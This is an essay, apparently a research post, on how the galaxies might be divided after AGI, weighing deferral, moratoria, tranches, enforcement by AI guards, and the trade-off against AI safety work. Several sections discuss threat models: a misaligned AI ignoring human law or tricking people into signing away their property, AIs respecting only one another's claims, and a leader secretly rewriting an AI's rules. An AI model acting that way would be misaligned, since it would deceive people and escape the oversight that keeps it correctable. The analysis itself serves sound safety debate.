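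The Russian comparison is weaker than it looks. Many Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse, whereas in *AI 2040* everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten, so hardly anyone would need to sell a galaxy to cover basic needs. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, even if most cared only slightly about their galaxies. Also, some of the largest Russian fortunes came from the loans-for-shares auctions of 1995, not from the vouchers. In those auctions, well-connected banks obtained stakes in oil and metals companies. But the comparison does hold in one respect, because people who had never owned a galaxy wouldn't know what one was worth, just as Russians who had never owned a share didn't know what a share was worth.

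The post's remedy is to ban all sales of claims, as well as loans against them and thousand-year leases. Existing law has similar bans. Most countries prohibit people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The obvious drawback is that somebody who wants nothing from space could no longer trade a galaxy for a better life on Earth. The post answers that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. But the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so the first shipment would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive.

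Another reader expected superintelligence to change public opinion about redistribution. People now defend inequality as a reward for hard work or as necessary for markets, and some oppose redistribution because they hope to be rich one day. None of these reasons would matter much after superintelligence, so voters might support far more redistribution than they do today. This favours deferral, because an early settlement would write the old opinions into property law just before people abandoned them. But a third reader argued that the very wealthy can buy laws that protect their wealth. If so, owners may be able to ignore public opinion by the time it changes.

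Dividing the universe between states carries a different danger, that a dictator could control a large share of it. One commenter worried about a plan in which the United States and China develop AGI together and China then does as it likes with part of the universe. If China's share were proportional to its population, it would get about 17 per cent, or 3.4 billion galaxies. The commenter estimated that a dictator could gain arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The scheme in *AI 2040* gives claims to persons and applies universal rights everywhere, which should help. But a prohibition on slavery and torture doesn't require elections, and a government that already controls its citizens could make them hand over their claims.

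Whether this is a reason to refuse a deal depends on what would happen without one. Suppose an autocracy would otherwise have some chance of taking the whole endowment. If the harm it does is proportional to the number of galaxies it rules, a deal that limits it to 17 per cent is better whenever that chance is above 17 per cent. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny over three billion galaxies is nearly as bad as over twenty billion should be much more reluctant, since the deal makes the smaller tyranny close to certain. The commenter didn't claim to have a better plan and acknowledged that competition between the great powers makes one hard to find.

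Other readers worried about dogmatism. One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that it was a good idea to give many galaxies to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, as an equal split would. A defender of the scheme pointed to its rules against slavery and torture and suggested adding a right to leave. The defender admitted that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write, but thought it would be surprising if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few hundred years, let alone a couple of thousand.

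The defender's main argument came from the wars of religion. Both sides thought it would be terrible if the other won, yet agreeing to tolerate each other has turned out better than most other deals anyone has tried. In space, the likely alternative is an all-out contest between ideas, and people who prefer that contest are betting that the winner will be better than liberalism.

This defence relies on beliefs changing over time, which AI might prevent. Another participant imagined a believer who tells an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and the assistant succeeds. Among billions of believers, somebody is bound to try this, and others would copy them to prove their loyalty. The defender thought few people would be both orthodox and strategic enough to do it. The other participant replied that people could simply imitate others without thinking strategically. The defender had also suggested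 a universal rule against making permanent commitments without some awareness of what one is giving up.

Toleration has worked partly because believers' children could change their minds. If parents can use AI to prevent that, a promise not to interfere protects the parents while harming their children. Nobody yet knows how well AI could keep a person committed to a creed for centuries, so this objection may be decisive or matter very little.

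The participant who raised this question wanted more attention to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This is also a form of deferral, carried out by AI. The defender liked the idea but said that a public plan has to fit into a paragraph that an ordinary clever reader would find fair, and that nobody has written such a paragraph for coherent extrapolated volition. Some people also object that a version of themselves who had thought for a thousand years might be so alien that they wouldn't want to be bound by its conclusions. Deferral therefore leaves open whose later judgement should count.

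These criticisms appeared within months of *AI 2040*'s publication in July 2026 and caused little more than some embarrassment. The same mistakes in a treaty could have been permanent. This is a strong reason to defer binding commitments but a weak reason to defer discussion, because people found the mistakes through discussion.

### Who keeps the question open?

Leaving the division to wiser people or AI systems works only if the endowment is still available to divide when they arrive. MacAskill thinks the default is "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely. He expects widespread settlement to start perhaps a few years after leaders realise it is coming.

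Governments are already making decisions about large-scale uses of space. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites into low orbit, roughly 80 times the number now active around Earth. The licence requires the first launch by November 2033 and the full constellation by 2040, according to Common Dreams' *The Orbital Enclosure*, an opinion piece opposed to the decision. One country's regulator has therefore decided how a company may use an orbit that every country shares, though the licence doesn't give anyone ownership of a planet. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket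 is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space.

Somebody therefore has to stop the grabbing while everyone else thinks, and Hanson (2021) argues against this in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*). In his view, many small social choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. To prevent all such changes for centuries, the world would need much stronger and more intrusive coordination than it needs to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. People would get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end, and it might go on forever, causing the lock-in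 it was meant to avoid.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress during a period set aside for reflection could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

Some readers of Hanson preferred a permanent reflection to the alternatives, which in their view include destruction by AI and a slow drift away from everything humans value. Hanson replied that he finds much to value in an unconstrained "Age of Em", his forecast of a world run by emulated human brains, and would choose it over an eternal reflection. So they disagree partly about what a good future contains. Another reader objected that Ord's reflection would take several centuries, but on most forecasts AI will have transformed the world within one or two, so the conclusions might come too late to matter.

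Hanson's argument is strong against a plan to halt every irreversible change, but much weaker against holding back one activity. He concedes that the world might slow change in a few areas for limited times. A moratorium on settling other stars would leave people free to invent, trade, migrate and change their minds about everything else.

Such a moratorium would also be fairly easy to police at first. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm of mirrors uses six hours of power to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies. If the swarm caught all the sun's light, each probe would take about nine years of humanity's present energy use, which nobody could divert in secret. But once energy use had grown a thousandfold, a probe would take only about three days' worth, and slower probes to nearby stars would need far less, so policing would have to improve as quickly as the economy grew.

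*AI 2040* shows how much monitoring and control a serious deferral needs. In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres throughout the 2030s. They also confine AI-driven growth to monitored zones, because if one economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the faster one would be nine times larger after ten years. Astral Codex Ten argues that any such agreement is unlikely to last fifty years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Each side might also have hidden about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which could produce a dangerous AI after a decade or so.

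The scenario avoids this difficulty by giving aligned AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040. After that, Scott Alexander would be content for the AI systems to take until 2100 to make sure that superintelligence is safe. Humanity can put off dividing the galaxies because it has already made another decision that would be very hard to reverse.

Parrack similarly changed his mind about ambitious space governance, which he had long opposed because he feared lock-in and tyranny. He now thinks that preventing catastrophe may require such governance, and that people might "softly" lock in definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that later generations could amend.

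### Bans, triggers, expiry dates and tranches

MacAskill has proposed several rules that would leave the question open. The simplest would delay large-scale use of space. Governments could ban the ownership or use of some resources, cap the quantity anyone may take, or require several countries to approve each claim. They could also rely on non-binding agreements, like the US-led Artemis Accords on lunar exploration, or on shared norms. Such rules might cover objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only what lies beyond it.

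A ban on seizing resources that applied only beyond the solar system would leave the asteroids and most of the sun's energy unprotected, and a lead there could determine who gets everything else. A near-term ban within the solar system would do more. MacAskill calculates that it would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, so the leading country would have much more to lose by signing.

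A conditional rule would take effect only after a specified event. MacAskill's examples are an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments that think such events impossible would expect to give up nothing by agreeing, so they might support a conditional rule even if they would reject a ban today.

But somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not want to acknowledge it. The economic trigger is easier to observe, though officials would have to agree on whether the space economy includes satellite television. It might also give little warning. A space economy at 1 per cent of Earth's has to double fewer than seven times, relative to Earth's, to catch up. Governments would have between six and seven years if each doubling takes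 a year, but only about 20 months if each takes three months. Intelsat, the international satellite network that MacAskill offers as a model, took nine years to move from interim to definitive agreements.

MacAskill would also like new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed this to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law therefore lapses after 19 years. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends expiry clauses for any major new institution. MacAskill thinks these clauses especially suit rules about space resources, because people aren't yet wise enough to decide how to use those resources.

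A law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years, so that it would lapse sooner if machines did more thinking. A law that lasted for 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate would lapse in less than four years if the world's computing doubled annually. That would suit a society in which AI systems did most of the deliberating, but human legislators might have too little time between one debate and the next.

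Expiry also works differently for permissions and prohibitions. When a 20-year licence to mine an asteroid runs out, the asteroid returns to common ownership, but when a 20-year ban runs out, whoever has the best rockets can start mining. A country that expected to be ahead by then could refuse to renew the ban. Drafters who want to keep options open should let titles expire by default and let prohibitions continue until a broad majority ends them, although the rule for prohibitions brings back some of Hanson's worry about vetoes. Letting a title expire also helps only if somebody can take the asteroid back, and twenty years of mining might have made the owner too strong for anyone to try.

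Releasing resources in tranches, as *AI 2040*'s space supplement suggests, would limit the damage from any single mistake. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to some later competition or civic process. Ord's affectable universe has 16.5 million such shells, and the first takes up about one part in 4.5 × 10²¹ of its volume, so almost everything would remain unallocated. But the first shell contains the solar system, where a temporary lead could become permanent. The post notes that people could use resources they already hold to improve themselves before the next round, so later rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair. A first tranche of distant galaxies would be much bigger, but its owners couldn't use it to win the second tranche.

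A rule can also settle one question and leave the rest open. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal would forbid any probe to leave without a superintelligent guard, and it suggests delaying launches until people have reflected carefully on what the guard should enforce. Legitimate authorities could update the guards afterwards, and the guards might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought considers this close to the minimum lock-in needed to avert catastrophe. But updates could travel no faster than light, so a reform would take at least ten million years to reach a galaxy ten million light years away.

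### Is a rule for waiting also a division?

Neither a moratorium on leaving the solar system nor a conditional ban divides the endowment, because neither gives anyone control over any part of it. People can argue for either without knowing whether digital people deserve galaxies or whether owners should be free to sell their galaxies.

Such rules still affect who is likely to end up with what. If one country would win a race held this decade, a twenty-year delay gives the others time to catch up, so the leader's negotiators will treat the proposal as a demand for part of what their country would have won. Similarly, if every launch to another star needs the consent of twenty governments, each can ask for a share in return, while a country without a vote has no consent to trade. Choosing the voters would therefore be a rough, provisional choice of who gets a share.

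Tranches go further, because each release divides part of the endowment. Releasing 10 per cent at the start would hand out about two billion galaxies based on present moral knowledge. Someone who believes that humanity is still too ignorant to divide the endowment can consistently campaign for a moratorium, a trigger or an expiry clause. To support that first tranche as well, they would have to think that getting the great powers to leave the other eighteen billion galaxies alone justifies a mistake with two billion.

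## Would a division agreed now still bind anyone after the transition?

A moratorium on settlement and a treaty that guarantees everyone some galaxies are both promises that someone would have to keep after machines hold most of the power. Many people who work on AI risk expect that nobody would keep them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, compared relying on human property law to writing "I own you" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, added that property has not been robust to changes this large in the past. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit called it "cope" to think that shares in an AI company may one day be worth galaxies.

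They argue that a property title is an entry in a government database, which has value because police, courts and ultimately soldiers will enforce it. The Aztecs were very rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. If a superintelligence can overpower any state, a title to a galaxy is worth whatever the AI, or whoever controls it, decides.

An agreement could fail because AI ignores human law, because a human winner breaks a promise, or because later generations overturn the terms. These failures have different remedies, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

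### Why some people expect wealth to last

The opposite view comes mainly from economics. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what happens to inequality once machines can do all the work. Today, as owners add machines, they run short of workers to operate them, so wages rise and the return on each machine falls. Robots that can build and run other robots would remove this limit, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Relative wealth would then stay fixed if every owner saved at the same rate and earned the same return, but the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would widen. Without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition, or to their heirs. When he shared the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will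 probably control all the galaxies.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a simpler version of the argument, in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's existing capital grows at the same rate and nobody's wealth ranking changes.

Trammell and Patel explore the implications of an economic model based on the assumption that humans still own the robots and courts still recognise the owners. But they do give some reasons to expect stability. AI could help prevent the wars and other shocks that used to destroy fortunes. It may also be much easier to commit an AI than a person to a policy, so the rich could set up trusts that their heirs cannot break.

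Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive too, even if nobody needs human workers. People can have power because they can destroy things, and the two hope to find a mild form of this leverage that would give everyone a say. A commenter on their essay objected that a threat such as an engineered virus endangers people more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people.

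*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that AI will entrench whoever is already powerful, but it counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. Such entrenchment helps the owner of a data centre more than someone who has been promised a galaxy, because the promise is worth nothing unless other people keep it, whereas the data centre does useful work regardless.

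### AI that ignores human law

An AI with goals of its own would have little reason to give the universe to a weaker species that might later replace it. It might not even need to break the law, because it could persuade or trick people into signing their property away. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes a ban on sales, which would void those agreements only as long as somebody could enforce it against the AI.

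Having many AIs might not help either. Countries often respect each other's borders because war would damage both sides, and AIs might respect each other's property for the same reason. But the AIs would have no such reason to respect human property, since humans could neither threaten them nor offer them much.

*AI rights for human safety* proposes bringing humans into the bargain by giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In its game-theoretic models, humans and AIs begin in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other, no matter what the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. The article argues that these rights could change this, because an AI that expects to profit from trading with humans for years has something to lose by attacking them.

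However, AIs that can own capital may end up with nearly all of it. Another objection in the comments on Trammell and Patel's essay is that AIs will know far more than humans about which new assets are worth owning, so the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. A guaranteed fraction of the endowment that nobody can sell would not shrink this way. But the AIs could still be tempted to confiscate it, because governments have often seized the property of rich groups that lacked political power while protecting everyone else's.

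Even a well-behaved AI might disregard present claims. If it cared directly about human welfare, it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. If it were loyal to one person, it would do what that person wanted. Existing claims would fare best if future AI worked roughly as AI companies now intend, following written rules that tell it to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some governing board. One defender of this possibility argues that the time between the first AI that works like a good remote employee and the arrival of superintelligence may be too short to change this arrangement. Politicians would then ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and the old economic order could continue.

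A more sceptical participant in the same debate put over 90 per cent probability on outcomes in which superintelligence does not care about property rights: misaligned AI, AI that acts on the values of humanity or some group, and AI that obeys a single person. These outcomes threaten shareholdings more than treaties. A leader whose AI obeyed only them could still order it to honour a treaty, and an AI that cared about fairness might respect an agreement that billions of people had endorsed.

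### A winner who breaks the promise

If AI does obey somebody, a division depends on whether that person or government keeps its word. Forethought warns that after AGI, the military and even the whole economy could in principle be aligned to a single person. A chief executive whose superintelligence obeyed only him could ignore the board's legal right to dismiss him. A rival country with a signed treaty would be in the same position as the board. So would anyone relying on a pledge like the Windfall Clause, once the company was stronger than the courts.

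The defender of continuity thinks this would be hard to do. The executive would have to replace the company's alignment researchers with accomplices skilled enough to do the work safely, then keep the change secret for months. The company would also need to be so far ahead that no competitor or government could intervene. Critics reply that a whole company could turn against the rest of the world, without anyone having to plot against its staff. They also suggest that an executive who controlled the document containing the AI's rules could replace it at the last moment.

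Governments may be no more reliable. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A democracy could agree to a division in good faith but become a dictatorship before it has to hand anything over.

Other countries can deter a breach only while they can hurt whoever commits it. Trammell and Patel note that whichever country attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions. They have some hope that AI will make agreements easier to enforce. AI monitors could catch cheating quickly, and an AI could commit to a punishment that a human government would be too afraid to carry out.

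A division agreed now would bind countries after the transition only if they build the commitment into their AI systems before one of them pulls ahead. Until they do, the treaty depends on ordinary trust and threats. An early agreement would therefore be more credible if it also let each side inspect the other's AI systems from an early date to confirm that they would uphold the terms.

### Later generations and the price of a galaxy

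Later generations may dislike the division they inherit. Landowners once kept estates in the family through the fee tail, a legal device that prevented each heir from selling the land. Trammell and Patel mention that most of the Western world abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. They also expect redistribution to become easier after the transition, as long as democracy lasts.

The estimate that a galaxy would sell for between $250 and $25,000 takes this risk into account. At the upper figure, all the galaxies together would be worth as much as everything people now own. If they are worth only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest, the price is $13,000 per galaxy. Someone with the world's average wealth, about $60,000, could buy two galaxies at $25,000 each.

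At the lower figure, all the galaxies together would cost about 1 per cent of the world's assets. If they sold for less, whoever was in power a thousand years later could reverse the sales as unfair or shoot down the buyers' probes. By then no probe could be more than a thousand light years from Earth, so no buyer would have reached even the nearest large galaxy.

These prices are in money invested in the stock market today, which assumes that an ordinary investor can match average growth until the auction. The estimate is a loose guess, and it would not apply if AI took over or if only the very rich had access to the best investments. One reader objected that nobody can keep a share of the world's wealth for that long without active management, and that the managers tend to end up owning it. Another doubted that today's capital would keep earning much once production no longer depended on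 it. Demand is also uncertain. Some people would value a galaxy 10 billion light years away almost as much as a nearby one, while people who want a traditional life on Earth would pay almost nothing for either.

The price would also depend on how likely buyers thought they were to keep what they bought. If a galaxy would be worth $25,000 with perfectly secure ownership, buyers who thought they had a 1 per cent chance of keeping it, and who didn't mind the risk, would pay $250. Doubt could therefore be self-fulfilling, because the low price would make the sale look unfair and give a later government a reason to cancel it.

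If this is right, a division's terms affect how long it lasts. Equal shares for everyone alive would give later majorities less reason to rebel than a cheap sale to a few thousand investors. But digital people born later with no share could still find the division unfair, and they might eventually be the majority.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal is the most developed plan for enforcing a division across space. It would put a superintelligent guard on every probe. Forethought cites a historical comparison in which empires held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did between England and Australia in the 19th century. A message to the Andromeda galaxy would take about ten million times as long.

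Forethought illustrates the difficulty using a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to devote some of his resources to creating as much happiness as possible, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. Earl can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, Earl might find out only after keeping his side of the bargain for two million years. Andy's neighbours could punish him, but that might be difficult and take a lot of resources, and they would rather strengthen their own defences.

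To prevent violations, a guard would need to remain stronger than everything else in its star system, so it would monitor large industrial facilities and make sure no new superintelligence could interfere with it. The guards could also enforce contracts like Earl and Andy's, if both parties asked, and perhaps collect taxes. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* independently develops a similar idea and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering similar ideas in 2022.

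The guards would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of guard failures, across all settled systems and the whole future, to be far below one. If each of 10²¹ stars had a guard and the guards failed independently, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²¹. Identical guards would not fail independently, since one bug could affect them all. Several designs would limit the damage from any single bug, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw, and one rogue star system might be enough to endanger the rest.

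The proposal also assumes that people have built aligned superintelligence, can prove that it will enforce only a narrow code, and control launches from the solar system. Slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves are harmless, but if one fast, self-copying probe left without a guard, a guard sent later might never catch it.

All of this would come after the most dangerous part of the transition. The guards could hold distant colonies to a division that people in the solar system had already accepted, so they mainly address the third kind of failure, in which later generations overturn the terms. They could not force the winner of a race on Earth to share, and a winner who controlled their design could even use them to keep everyone else out.

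### What an early agreement is worth

These risks can be combined into a rough estimate:

value of an early agreement = chance that AI is aligned × chance that the parties keep the terms × gain over what they would have agreed later

The second probability is conditional on AI being "aligned", meaning that it does what some human government or group intends. We should average the gain only over futures in which the parties keep the terms, because the parties most likely to keep a promise to share are often the ones who would have shared anyway.

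Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and an agreement promises 10 per cent of the endowment to everyone outside the winning country. The table divides possible winners into three types. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Type of winner | Chance, if AI is aligned | Outsiders' share without the agreement | Outsiders' share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share anyway | 30% | 10% | 10% |
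| Shares only because it promised to | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Takes everything regardless | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The winner keeps the terms in 40 per cent of these futures. In a quarter of those cases the agreement gains the outsiders 10 percentage points, and in the rest it gains them nothing, so the average gain is 2.5 points. The agreement is therefore worth

0.5 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5 percentage points

of the endowment, or 100 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

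This is easy to overestimate. Outsiders would get an average of 3 per cent without an agreement, but putting the gain at 10 − 3 = 7 points would give a result of 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly three times too high. The gain can also be negative, if waiting would have led to a wiser division.

### Contracts and norms

A contract makes a difference only if the winner would share because they had promised to. If such winners made up 1 per cent of all winners instead of 10 per cent, the agreement in the example would be worth only 0.05 percentage points.

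Spreading a norm can change what a winner wants to do, so it can help even if no contract could bind anyone. If years of public argument turned 2 per cent of winners from taking everything to sharing willingly, that would be worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points. With these numbers, the contract is worth more than the norm only if over 2 per cent of winners would share solely because they had promised to.

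Norms can also work without every government agreeing to them. They can influence the staff of AI companies, the voters who may later choose between sharing resources and seizing them, and the people who write the rules that AI systems follow. Even if a new regime abandons its predecessor's treaties, many of its officials will have grown up with the same idea of a fair share. Harmful norms can spread in the same way. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that what widely read scenarios treat as acceptable affects which policies governments will consider.

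Norms would not constrain an AI that ignores human wishes altogether, and AI could also change what people want. The commenter who expected AIs to end up owning nearly all capital pointed out that culture shapes people's preferences, so a belief in sharing might not survive if AI reshaped the culture during the transition.

A treaty can help spread a norm even if nobody can enforce it, because it shows later negotiators what governments once considered fair. But it is dangerous for a country to rely on such a treaty for its security. The Netherlands, for instance, would be unwise to trade away its leverage over the chip supply chain for a title to 100 million galaxies.

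## Does this work take effort away from preventing catastrophe?

Dividing the galaxies fairly benefits no one if humanity dies out first. Many of the people who could work on a division could also work on preventing AI from killing or permanently overpowering humanity, so time spent on the first may leave less for the second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known advocate of putting survival first. In 2003 he wrote that utilitarians who want as much total happiness as possible should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting for the good of the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By this rule, work on a division is worthwhile only if it makes catastrophe less likely. Some supporters think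 a division would do this, because rivals sure of a share would have less reason to race. But others want a division because it would make the future better, even if no safer, and maxipok gives that aim no weight.

### Does anything matter besides survival?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok with an imaginary choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If a free and safe future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, but someone following maxipok would still accept it.

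Bostrom has suggested that maxipok would be right if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it could be, because people who had avoided catastrophe would then have little left to gain. Forethought considers three reasons to expect this pattern and rejects them all.

One argument is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. But a dictator who lived forever could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Another argument is that value may have an upper limit. A hundred billion happy people on an unspoilt Earth might already be close to the best possible outcome, with little need for resources from other stars. Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, though, so a bad owner of distant galaxies could still do enormous harm.

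The last reason is that the best use of a galaxy might be thousands of times better than an ordinary use, which would make every future but the best look worthless. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that several groups may end up sharing space. If one group uses its galaxies as well as possible and the rest waste theirs, the value of the future depends on that group's share, and could be anything from nothing to the maximum. Giving that group a slightly larger share would then improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

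This shows that shares matter, but not that dividing the endowment is better than letting one party win it all. Suppose that, of five groups with different values, one would use the galaxies very well and the other four would waste them. If each group has an equal chance of winning everything, the average result is a fifth of the potential value, which is the same amount that equal shares would guarantee. Someone who values each additional galaxy equally therefore gains nothing from division unless it gives groups that would use the galaxies well more than they could expect to win, or lets the groups trade.

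Improvements also have to last. Forethought thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, so decisions about who owns what could affect everything that follows. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is less sure, and warns in its profile of the field, *Space governance*, that later decisions could undo early work on rules for space, especially if AI brings wide social and political change first.

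### Survival times quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the two aims using a simple model:

value = chance of survival × quality of the future given survival

Survival here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century through extinction or permanent AI takeover. Quality is a percentage of the best future people could realistically achieve. MacAskill thinks the chance of survival is above 80 per cent and the quality below 10 per cent. Using 80 and 10 for illustration, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

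Making survival certain would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

The same model shows when a diversion of effort pays. Suppose moving people to work on a division lowers the chance of survival by s and raises quality by q. Forethought's paper separates the effect of any action into a part that comes from survival and a part that comes from quality. With MacAskill's figures, the total change is

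−0.1 × s + (0.8 − s) × q

which is positive when

q > 0.1s / (0.8 − s), or about s/8 when s is small.

So if the move lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, it has to raise quality by slightly more than an eighth of a percentage point.

A gain of an eighth of a percentage point sounds easy to achieve only because quality starts so low. Raising quality from 10 to 10.125 per cent is a proportional gain of 1.25 per cent, which is the same proportion lost when the chance of survival falls from 80 to 79 per cent. The trade is worthwhile only if people can improve the quality of the future by a larger proportion than they reduce the chance of having one.

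People could also dispute the starting figures. Someone who would be content with a hundred billion happy people might put quality at 90 per cent, and someone who expects AI to go badly might put survival at 20 per cent.

| Chance of survival | Quality given survival | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making quality perfect | Quality needed to offset one point of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
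| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.13 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 points |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.6 points |

Anyone who accepts either of the last two rows should put survival first unless improving the future's quality is much easier. Much of the dispute over diversion is therefore about how good the future will be by default, which surveys of AI risk can't settle.

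MacAskill argues that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future will probably be worse than average. This favours work on quality. If the futures that safety work rescues are worth 5 per cent, half as much as the rest, each percentage point added to the chance of survival is worth half as much. The required gain in quality then falls from an eighth to a sixteenth.

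### How much of the gap could a division close?

Humanity would gain 0.72 by solving every problem that keeps a surviving civilisation from the best possible future. People would have to find out what is good, want it, avoid creating suffering and never let a tyrant take over. Dividing the cosmic endowment would contribute to only part of this.

In the made-up example with three types of winner, an early agreement moved an average of 1 per cent of the endowment to outsiders in futures where some human group controlled AI. Suppose the outsiders would achieve 30 per cent of what is possible with each galaxy, and the winner only 10 per cent. The agreement then raises the quality of the future by

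0.01 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

In MacAskill's model this is worth 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016, while making survival certain is worth 0.02, about twelve times as much. Closing the whole quality gap would be worth 36 times as much as making survival certain, but a division would close only a small part of that gap.

However, nobody can make survival certain, so it is more useful to compare what a few more people could do for each cause. AI safety organisations have the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Suppose that together they raise the chance of survival by five percentage points over their careers, with each contributing equally. If three of them switch to working on a division, the chance of survival falls by about 0.014 points. The agreement would raise quality by 0.2 points, which is worth 1.6 points of survival because each point of quality is worth eight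 of survival. The three therefore break even if they raise the chance of such an agreement by about one in 120.

That would be remarkable for three people, but it isn't absurd when governments have hardly discussed the subject. If 300 people switched, the chance of survival would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, and to compensate they would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 85 points. On these numbers, a small research group may be worthwhile, but moving large numbers of people out of AI safety would almost certainly be a mistake.

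Several things could change the result. The 1,100th person in a field usually adds less than the average person, since others have already taken the most useful jobs, so safety work would lose less when someone switches. The first few people in a new field often have the best opportunities, but they may find that nothing they do has any effect. If a division allowed trades in which people with ordinary tastes keep the Milky Way and others settle the rest, it could close much more of the quality gap. If the three people who switched were each ten times as productive as the average safety worker, they would have to raise the chance of an agreement by one in twelve.

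MacAskill says the strongest argument against his own position is doubt about what anyone can achieve. He is confident that work on quality is roughly as important as work on survival, but not that it should come first. He also lists other ways to improve quality, such as preventing a few people from seizing power and giving AI good, reflective values. Someone convinced by the 0.72 figure could spend their career on either of these, so work on a division has to compete with them as well as with work on survival.

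### Researchers

Very few people work on space governance for the sake of the long-term future. JordanStone, who is one of them, estimated in an online comment that they add up to about three full-time workers. Lists of people in the field include 10 to 15 names, most of them part-time workers, and he was about 90 per cent sure that he knew everyone. 80,000 Hours had put the total at perhaps one full-time worker. Not all of this work is about how to divide the galaxies, so even fewer people work on that.

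AI safety is hundreds of times larger than long-term space governance. It had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. These figures leave out many academics and company researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations. The field grew by an average of three people every five days, so even if everyone in long-term space governance would otherwise have joined AI safety, losing them would have delayed its growth by less than a week.

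A headcount alone understates how much effort this work would take away from preventing catastrophe, because some people are much harder to replace than others. Fellowship programmes in technical AI safety expect to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. Most are junior and need supervision, and organisations struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise them. Organisations also have trouble finding senior managers, experienced political operators, and people who understand both policy and the technology. A good plan for sharing outer space would need some of the same people.

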